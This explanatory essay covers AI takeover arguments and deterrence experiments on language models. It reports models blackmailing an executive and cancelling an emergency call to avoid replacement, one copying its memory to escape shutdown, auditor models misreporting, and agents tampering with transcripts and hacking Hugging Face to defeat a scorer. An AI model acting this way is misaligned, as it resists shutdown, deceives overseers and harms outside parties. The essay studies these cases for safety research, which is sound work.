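Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that superintelligences wanting a great deal of energy would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the solar system is large and Earth's share is small. He imagines them enclosing the Sun in a shell that captures all its light. Leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of that light. The same proportion of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who wants it.

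People could offer the AI something in return, but Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might want a biscuit, but he can buy one for less elsewhere. Thompson claims that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI cannot be punished, people cannot escape and the AI is impatient. But that claim holds only while people are the easiest source of something the AI wants.

Yudkowsky argues that even if some superintelligences were content with less, companies would keep building AIs until one wanted all the sunlight. If a company's AI ran off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This seems right as long as companies remain free to keep building and the contented AIs don't stop them.

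Yudkowsky's point is that an AI with no wish for humans to survive has no reason to spare them just because doing so would take few resources. If it wanted them to survive even slightly, the small amount needed would matter a great deal. He notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everybody, which is a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Some of his readers complained that Arnault was a poor example because he has given large sums to charity, but Arnault chose those causes, and people could not count on an AI choosing to help them.

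Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that even that slight wish could be enough to save people, estimating that keeping them alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. The AI might accept this because it cared a little about people, or because some other powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, cared and offered it something in return. The essay gives about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive of this kind.

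A small motive to spare people could still fail to protect them. A month's delay might matter a lot to an AI in a hurry, and AIs racing each other might be unable to accept one. An AI might also never act on something it cared about so little. People might die in the takeover itself, before the sunlight needed to keep them alive became relevant. Allowing for all this, Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly puts the chance of billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%.

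These are guesses, as the Redwood essay acknowledges, and they depend mostly on whether an AI would care about people at all. One reader who accepted the rest of the reasoning put the chance that it would care even a little at 10–15% at most. Keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, but that protects them less than they might hope. The AI could keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, and it would still be in charge even in the best of these outcomes.

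### Doubts about its own strength

A superintelligence might also hold back because it could not be sure that nobody could punish it. Its apparent victory might be a test, or a stronger AI might exist elsewhere in the universe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that ruling this out could take millions of years, and that an AI that had killed its creators would look like a bad partner to any equal it met. Another replies that killing creatures who cannot retaliate is weak evidence of how an AI would treat an equal.

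Small doubts hardly matter to an AI with a break-even chance of 40%, but they can be decisive when sparing people takes very few resources. If an AI has already taken control and letting people live would use a billionth of its resources, then even a two-in-a-billion chance of losing everything as punishment for killing them is enough to make sparing them worthwhile.

But leaving people alive also carries a risk. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that an AI might want to get rid of them early, before they could create other AIs. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that survivors would build a rival that took half of everything. On average, it would lose 500 billionths of everything, far more than it stood to lose from either the sunlight or the punishment in the last example. It could reduce the risk by taking away people's computers and guarding them closely, which might take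 few more resources than leaving them free. So an AI like this might let people live, but it would have good reason to make sure they could never threaten it again.

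## Language models threatened with shutdown or told they may be caught

Researchers cannot yet test these arguments on a superintelligence, but they can test how existing AI systems respond to threats. Since 2025 they have placed language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in fictional workplaces. They record what a model does when they include an email about the company's plan to replace it, or a note in its instructions that somebody may check its work. The results are at best a rough guide to how a powerful AI would respond, because these models are much weaker than a superintelligence and it is unclear whether they have lasting goals.

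### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these tests in 2025, using 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI that read all the email of a fictional company and could send messages without asking anyone. The emails revealed that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, would replace Alex with a new system later that day, and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had an instruction to serve American interests, while the company was adopting a more global outlook that the new system would share. Other emails showed that Alex had no honest way to prevent the replacement, because colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind and the rest of the board could not be reached.

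Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and the average for all 16 models was 62%. The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. To test the threat alone, they gave Alex no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. To test the conflict alone, they kept the clashing goals, but the emails guaranteed that Alex would not be replaced. Instead of blackmail, this second version gave Alex the chance to leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival company that claimed to share Alex's goal.

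| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
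| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% | 60% |

When models faced neither pressure, none blackmailed anyone, and one leaked the blueprints in a single run. In this scenario, at least, the threat of being shut down and replaced was enough to make models more dangerous on average, raising blackmail from zero to a third of runs. The effect varied widely, from none in some models to very large in others.

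The last column shows the risk of relying only on assurances of survival. These models were guaranteed to keep running, and leaking the blueprints would not have increased their influence in the company, yet every one of them leaked in at least some runs. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone merely to survive, but it leaked in 99% of runs to advance its assigned goal. An AI like that needs assurance about its goal as well as its survival.

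Anthropic also tried a more extreme version, which it called extremely contrived. Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and Alex could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. With both pressures present, seven of the ten models tested cancelled the call in more than half of runs, although they had been instructed to cancel only false alarms.

In the version with only a threat, six models blackmailed Kyle in more than half of runs, even after reading that the new system had the same priorities. This is puzzling if survival is just a means to an end, because the replacement would pursue the same ends. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about its priorities. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of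 a wish to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

### A threat that good behaviour could not avert

Kyle's plan was a poor threat in Schelling's sense because he meant to replace Alex whatever it did, so Alex had nothing to gain by leaving him alone. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to Alex and being replaced is worth 0, whether or not it tries blackmail first. The break-even chance of success is then (0 − 0)/(100 − 0), or zero, so an AI that cared only about survival would try blackmail however unlikely it was to work.

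These results support the prediction that an AI will fight if it expects to be shut down whatever it does. They don't show how models would respond if Kyle promised to keep Alex running as long as it behaved, which is the situation the argument from self-preservation is about. Researchers could easily test this by changing a few emails, although the models might not believe the promise.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that when Gomez gave ten models an externally governed channel for escalating their concerns, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. This suggests that many models turn to blackmail only when they see no legitimate way to object. But the channel may also have led the models to think outsiders were watching, so fear of being caught could explain part of the drop.

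Gomez also found that two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, sometimes used sensitive information to pressure people even when the models' goals and autonomy were not under threat. Anthropic's test without such pressures had found no blackmail. Removing the threat of shutdown is therefore a sensible precaution, but some models may coerce people even without that threat.

### What newer models do

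The 2025 blackmail rates are out of date for several developers. The latest Claude and GPT models tested in the original scenario almost never blackmail Kyle, though some recent DeepSeek and Gemini models still do so in most runs. In a small replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models clearly refused to leak documents. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were cut off by the length limit, but these were refusing too. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less well-known scenarios.

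In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier Claude models' bad behavior mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools such as email. They think that when the model was acting alone in an office, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

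Their remedies involved no threats. Training a model on documents about its intended character, together with stories in which AIs behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the test. This only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their moral dilemmas, worked equally well.

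This is encouraging for training but offers little support for deterrence. A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle because it thinks blackmail is wrong would refuse even if it didn't fear him. But a low score in one scenario can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

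Researchers have therefore looked for other failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) tested models such as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a wide range of simulated jobs. Most of the misconduct they describe had little to do with survival. Some models helped a company founder conceal a suspicious payment from investors, and one encouraged a nervous employee to disclose confidential safety results.

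In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, it made copies of its memory to avoid being deleted and kept one of them secret. In another, Gemini had made unauthorised changes to a company's security systems, and tried to cover them up after it learned that it could lose its access for such changes. The penalty gave it a reason to hide what it had already done. These are single cases that researchers found by searching, so they show only that such behaviour is possible.

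The researchers measured one kind of misconduct more systematically. In each run, an AI company was about to start an experiment that would change what a model could report about itself, and the model assisting with the work had objected on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. It had reasoned that the team would restart the work if it cancelled it openly. Of 11 other models, one interfered secretly in a single run, and most of the rest sometimes interfered openly. No one had threatened Gemini with shutdown. It was trying to protect another model, and a threat to its own survival might not outweigh that motive.

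### Stating the chance of an audit

The threat of shutdown had provoked models partly because they faced it whatever they did. A model risks being caught only if it does something wrong, so that risk is a better test of deterrence. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested it on three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The models faced deactivation, as in Anthropic's scenario, but their instructions also gave the probability of an audit as 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%.

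Harmful behaviour declined as the stated probability of being caught rose, by between 18 and 49 percentage points depending on the model. The models also discussed this probability more in their written reasoning when it was higher. This is the most direct evidence so far that the prospect of being caught can restrain a language model. But the restraint is partial, since even a fall of 49 points from the 96% that Anthropic measured for Opus 4 would leave a model misbehaving in nearly half of runs.

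Surprisingly, the audits deterred some models that were about to be deactivated. Suppose blackmail succeeds half the time if nobody checks and always fails if somebody does. With a 95% chance of an audit, it succeeds 2.5% of the time, which is still better than certain deactivation. An AI that cared only about survival would therefore go ahead, so the models that held back must have been responding to something else.

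Perhaps they regarded exposure as worse than deactivation, or were reluctant enough to do wrong that a small chance of success didn't sway them. They may also have read the mention of an audit as a reminder of the rules. In the 2025 study, Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, and this lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% without any threat. But a reminder can't fully explain the audit result, because the rate depended on the stated chance of an audit, and even a model told the chance was 0% had been reminded of audits.

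A company could still use audits to reduce misconduct without knowing which explanation is right. But the explanation matters for predicting what a more capable AI would do. A model that holds back out of reluctance might become safer with better training, whereas one that is weighing its chances of getting away with misconduct would become more dangerous as those chances improved.

### Consequences that fall on others

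The experiment on audits also varied the stated consequences of misbehaviour. Some instructions said the company would lay off members of the engineering team, and others said it would deactivate other instances of the AI. Neither warning had a consistent effect on harmful behaviour, even though the models generally acknowledged these consequences in their reasoning.

The certainty of being caught deters human crime more than the severity of the punishment does. The experiment is comparable on certainty, but it did not test severity, because the engineers and the other instances bore the consequences and the model making the decision faced no additional penalty. A test of marginal deterrence would hold the audit probability at, say, 50% and vary what the model itself stood to lose, for example by threatening to delete its weights or retrain it with different goals.

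An AI that cared equally about all its copies should have been alarmed by a threat to deactivate other instances. These models mostly weren't, which suggests that threats against their copies would be a weak deterrent. But they may not have believed the threat, or may have thought of the other instances as colleagues rather than as themselves.

An earlier experiment varied the risk of discovery without threatening the model with shutdown. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a company in financial trouble. GPT-4 received a tip about a coming merger, which it identified as inside information it should not use. It usually traded on the tip anyway, then usually gave its manager a different reason. When the researchers made discovery seem more likely, it traded on the tip less often.

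GPT-4 is now a very old model, but the set-up was closer to ordinary crime than Anthropic's was. GPT-4 could ignore the tip, have a poor quarter and go on working, so it had a tolerable alternative to breaking the law, just as the thief in Becker's model can earn an honest living.

### Auditors that are also models

A stated audit probability means little if the auditor doesn't report what it finds, and companies increasingly use language models to check other models. To test how reliable these checks are, Lynch and colleagues collected 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help maintain a mass surveillance system. They then asked various models whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

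When warned that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered the question incorrectly 85.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% when warned that a "yes" would have this effect. It often acknowledged the refusal in its reasoning before denying it. A stricter definition of compliance reduced its error rate under the first warning to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to answer instead. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models from outside Anthropic were wrong between 1% and 14% of the time under the first warning. But the researchers had chosen cases about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison may be unfair to Claude.

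The result matters for deterrence because it shows that an auditor may protect conduct it approves of, although nobody was asking Mythos Preview to excuse blackmail and many people would sympathise with its motive. Suppose a company audits half of an AI's work, and the auditing model excuses four out of five of the offences it sees. The chance of an offence being reported is then 10%, and an AI that knows how its auditor judges offences will act on that figure rather than on the 50% in its instructions.

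### Threats between models

People usually threaten AIs to stop them doing something, but an AI competing with an opponent may also have to respond to threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

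Opponents seldom backed down when threatened. After 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included signals and threats as well as attacks, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. After moves at the level of actual nuclear use, the figure was 18%. No model chose even a small concession. Payne found that the few successful threats came from models that had already shown they would carry them out. But the 25% rate doesn't show that threats were useless unless opponents backed down at least as often without being threatened.

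Believable threats did not always make the games safer. When two copies of Claude played each other, each had good reason to believe the other's threats, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. By contrast, in games without a deadline, opponents expected GPT-5.2 to show restraint, so they pushed further, and it lost every game against another model.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a fixed end. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, and it won six of eight games. Facing certain defeat at the deadline, it had little left to lose, much like an AI that expects to be shut down at a set time. Even then it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, though simulated accidents twice escalated its attacks to that level. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may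 not be the only cause.

These games are better evidence of how models reason about threats than of how they would respond to threats against themselves. No model would lose anything if its fictional country was destroyed. The instructions made some leaders risk-takers and told some that their opportunity might not come again. A model that plays an aggressive leader aggressively is following its instructions. Still, the study shows that training a model to be restrained does not guarantee restraint when the alternative is certain defeat.

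### Models that recognise a test

A problem with all of these experiments is that the model may know or suspect that the scenario isn't real. Anthropic investigated this by telling Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before doing anything else. In 500 runs, it said it was in a test 65% of the time and in a real deployment 21% of the time, and it didn't commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called tests.

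Being asked the question seems, by itself, to have made Opus 4 less likely to blackmail Kyle. Even if it had blackmailed him in every run where it did not give a definite answer, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% when it faced replacement without being asked.

The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% does not prove that Opus 4 behaved better because it believed it was being tested. Thinking more carefully in some runs might have led it both to suspect a test and to leave Kyle alone. Its written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its choice. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* avoided the first problem by telling models that the scenario was an evaluation. Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour then fell about as far as it had under a high chance of an audit, R1's fell partway, and Opus 4's hardly changed. The audit warning may therefore have worked on Sonnet 4 partly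 by suggesting that the whole situation was a test.

A model that recognizes tests can look much safer than it is. Suppose a model blackmails people in 55% of situations it thinks are real and in 6.5% of those it thinks are tests. Researchers will measure a rate of 55% if it mistakes every test for a real situation, but only about 9% if it recognizes 95% of the tests, even though it will behave no better in real situations.

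Researchers can partly check whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test by altering the model's internal workings. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%, so the 0% rate depended partly on recognising the test. But 7% is far below Sonnet 4's 79%, so recognition probably explains only a small part of the improvement, unless the suppression was incomplete.

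Another objection is that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic revised the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved, left the models few alternatives and put Kyle's affair next to the news of the replacement, which makes a reader likely to connect them. The rates therefore don't measure how often an AI doing an ordinary job would blackmail someone. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study. Comparisons between versions of a scenario, such as a threat with no threat or a 5% with a 95% chance of an audit, are better evidence than any single rate, because the versions are contrived in much the same way.

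Some critics would add that the models were only playing a part. They may well be right, and Kutasov and colleagues' account of dramatic stories supports them. Role-playing is a good reason to doubt that the models were afraid of anything, but it is less reassuring about their conduct, because a model with access to real email can blackmail a real person while playing a part.

If models behave well because they think somebody is watching, deterrence works only as long as they think so. Developers might be able to use this, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use has to treat every real opportunity as a possible test. Opus 4 guessed "test" about three times as often as "real", so it might carry much of that caution into real use. The protection weakens as models get better at telling the difference. A model that could always tell would pass its tests and show the 55% rate of misbehavior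 only in real use.

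## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Kyle, this victim was real. The agents wrote out much of their reasoning as they went, so it is possible to look for signs that they feared the consequences.

Two long accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For its investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts.

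### What the agents were after

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from each other. About 95% of those that later joined the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards reduced.

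Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some found that they could leave each other notes in a shared software store. This grew into a main message board, where about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without carrying out the attack. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way.

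Hundreds of OpenAI's agents set out to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. About 700 joined the attack, which escalated on 11 July. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they had taken private data and source code and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems.

METR had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these classifications closely, but they fit the impression of an employee who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation. According to Fortune (2026), the employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

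The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI had not set up a scorer to read transcripts, so, as METR understands it, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed.

### How an imaginary audit made things worse

The expected check deterred some cheating. Many agents were reluctant to rely on a computed flag, and some warned newcomers not even to look at theirs, because seeing it would "poison" their transcripts. But agents also responded by trying to defeat the check. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% faked some entries, apparently only as small trials. In the laboratory experiment on audits, models could only take the stated probability of an audit as given, whereas these agents had days to work on lowering it.

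The agents also had little to lose. An agent that could pass honestly risked losing its chance to pass if it cheated, but an agent with an impossible task had no such chance to lose. Its break-even chance was therefore zero, like Alex's when Kyle planned to replace it no matter what it did. According to METR's description, the instructions threatened agents only with failure, which those with impossible tasks already expected.

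OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This doesn't prove that a fair chance of passing kept the other agents honest, since agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the board.

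"Poisoned" agents were in a similar position even if their tasks were possible. They believed that they had already earned the maximum penalty, though that penalty was imaginary. Marginal deterrence therefore failed, because they thought another offence could not increase their punishment. Other agents used this belief to recruit them for risky experiments. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it was poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the results could save hundreds of others.

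### Detection, shutdown and punishment

METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid being noticed by people, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. The clearest examples were the innocent-sounding descriptions they attached to malicious changes. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

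Neither report says whether the agents feared shutdown or punishment by humans. METR ran twelve searches across all its transcripts, for such things as deceiving humans and helping other agents, but none for this fear. Neither report quotes an agent worrying that OpenAI would delete or retrain it because of the attack. The investigators would probably have noticed such worries if they had been common, but they may have missed a few.

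The agents may have had more reason to expect a reward than a punishment. OpenAI found that models had sometimes been rewarded in training for using forbidden means to get around broken or restricted tasks. In one training run for the research model, such probing became more common over time. To deter the agents, a threat of punishment would have had to overcome the effect of those rewards.

Agents wrote about the end of their own runs, which came when they submitted an answor used up their compute budget. Some were willing to end early to help the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer, which thought it was poisoned, agreed. Another agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

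Other agents were more careful. After one volunteer tried to force its system to reset and never reported back, the rest became much more cautious about that experiment. Another agent had prepared a trial that might have shown how to fool the scorer, but dropped it minutes before submitting because it estimated that the trial would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of ruining the agent's own result.

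The prospect of a loss could clearly deter these agents. But the loss at stake was their chance of passing, and attacking Hugging Face didn't seem to threaten that.

### The few that held back

Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, although many recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused altogether, concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious and that it should avoid them. A second agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines and decided not to, citing "huge ethical risks", but it kept exploring with stolen credentials. When a third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get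 access), and the third agent complied.

All of these agents gave ethical reasons or said that the act was outside their task, and none of the quoted passages mentions a penalty. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the little restraint there was came from something closer to conscience than to fear. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, proposed naming the agent that refused so that people could honour it.

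None of the agents alerted humans to what the others were doing, and METR found only three to six cases in which one even considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Brin's scheme depends on AIs reporting each other for a reward, but these agents had no reward for reporting and no obvious channel for it. They were also generally inclined to help their "peers", and a reward would have had to overcome that.

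### Nine days to find the culprit

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity. OpenAI staff trace it to ExploitGym agents but decide not to stop the run |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared software store offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face takes off |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
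| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the research model's family and locked away the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several parts. OpenAI made the connection partly by luck, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating what looked like a separate problem. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that Hugging Face had already done so.

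Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. The software store was repaired in early July, but the agents were using it to communicate again about a day after the tests restarted.

The shutdowns that followed only loosely fit the definition of retaliation. OpenAI presents them as containment, and they would have made sense even if no AI ever learned of them, so in Schelling's terms they were brute force. They could deter a later model only if it learned of them and cared about being shut down.

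### Who paid for it

The agents most responsible had stopped running before anyone could punish them. METR identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of which had stopped by early on 12 July, along with many other agents. METR doesn't know why they stopped but suspects that an outside process killed them. That can hardly have been a punishment, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

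By 20 July, OpenAI could act only against the models and the agents still running on them. It locked the research model's weights in restricted storage but did not delete them. This might matter to an AI that cares about its future copies, but the coordinators never learned of it. GPT-5.6 Sol remained in use, and METR relied on it to analyse the transcripts. METR acknowledges this as a weakness because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

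Stopping the agents also left in place the keys and code they had stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. If an earlier agent's only goal was to help its peers, this served that goal days after the agent had stopped running.

The agents stole private data from Hugging Face, which had done nothing to provoke the attack and had to clean up its systems. OpenAI lost the use of a research model, had to rebuild part of its infrastructure, and suffered embarrassing publicity. Unlike the agents, OpenAI will still exist when the next incident happens and has money and a reputation to protect, so the prospect of similar losses may well make it more careful.

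Punishing developers may also lead them to hide incidents. METR's investigators write that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. If companies suffer mainly for incidents that become public, they have a reason to conceal incidents as well as to prevent them.

### Faster humans and more capable agents

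OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

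If that is right, people were slow in July largely because they weren't looking, and a faster response could stop agents before they finish. If agents know about it, this is deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it unlikely to succeed. It is useful even if they don't know. But it works only while agents reason openly. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and a more capable agent that did fear shutdown might avoid leaving such evidence. The pause rule will also stop some harmless agents, which matters if later systems want to keep running.

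Ordinary instructions might have done more to prevent the break-in than any threat. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in its public products, which include encouragement to stay within bounds. This result is preliminary, and the same instructions might not restrain an AI that had decided to ignore them.

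The incident was a poor test of whether fear of retaliation works, because nobody had threatened these agents with anything worse than failing. It cannot show that a believable threat of shutdown would not have deterred them, or how an AI with plans lasting years would have responded to one. METR did not examine whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances.

The break-in shows that a large group of agents can do serious damage without hostility towards anyone and without any apparent wish to survive. Threatening a single agent would have done little to deter those that were willing to end their own runs for the group. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, but more capable agents could make the next attack harder to trace.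 OpenAI traced this one partly because the agents had left stolen credentials where its staff could find them.
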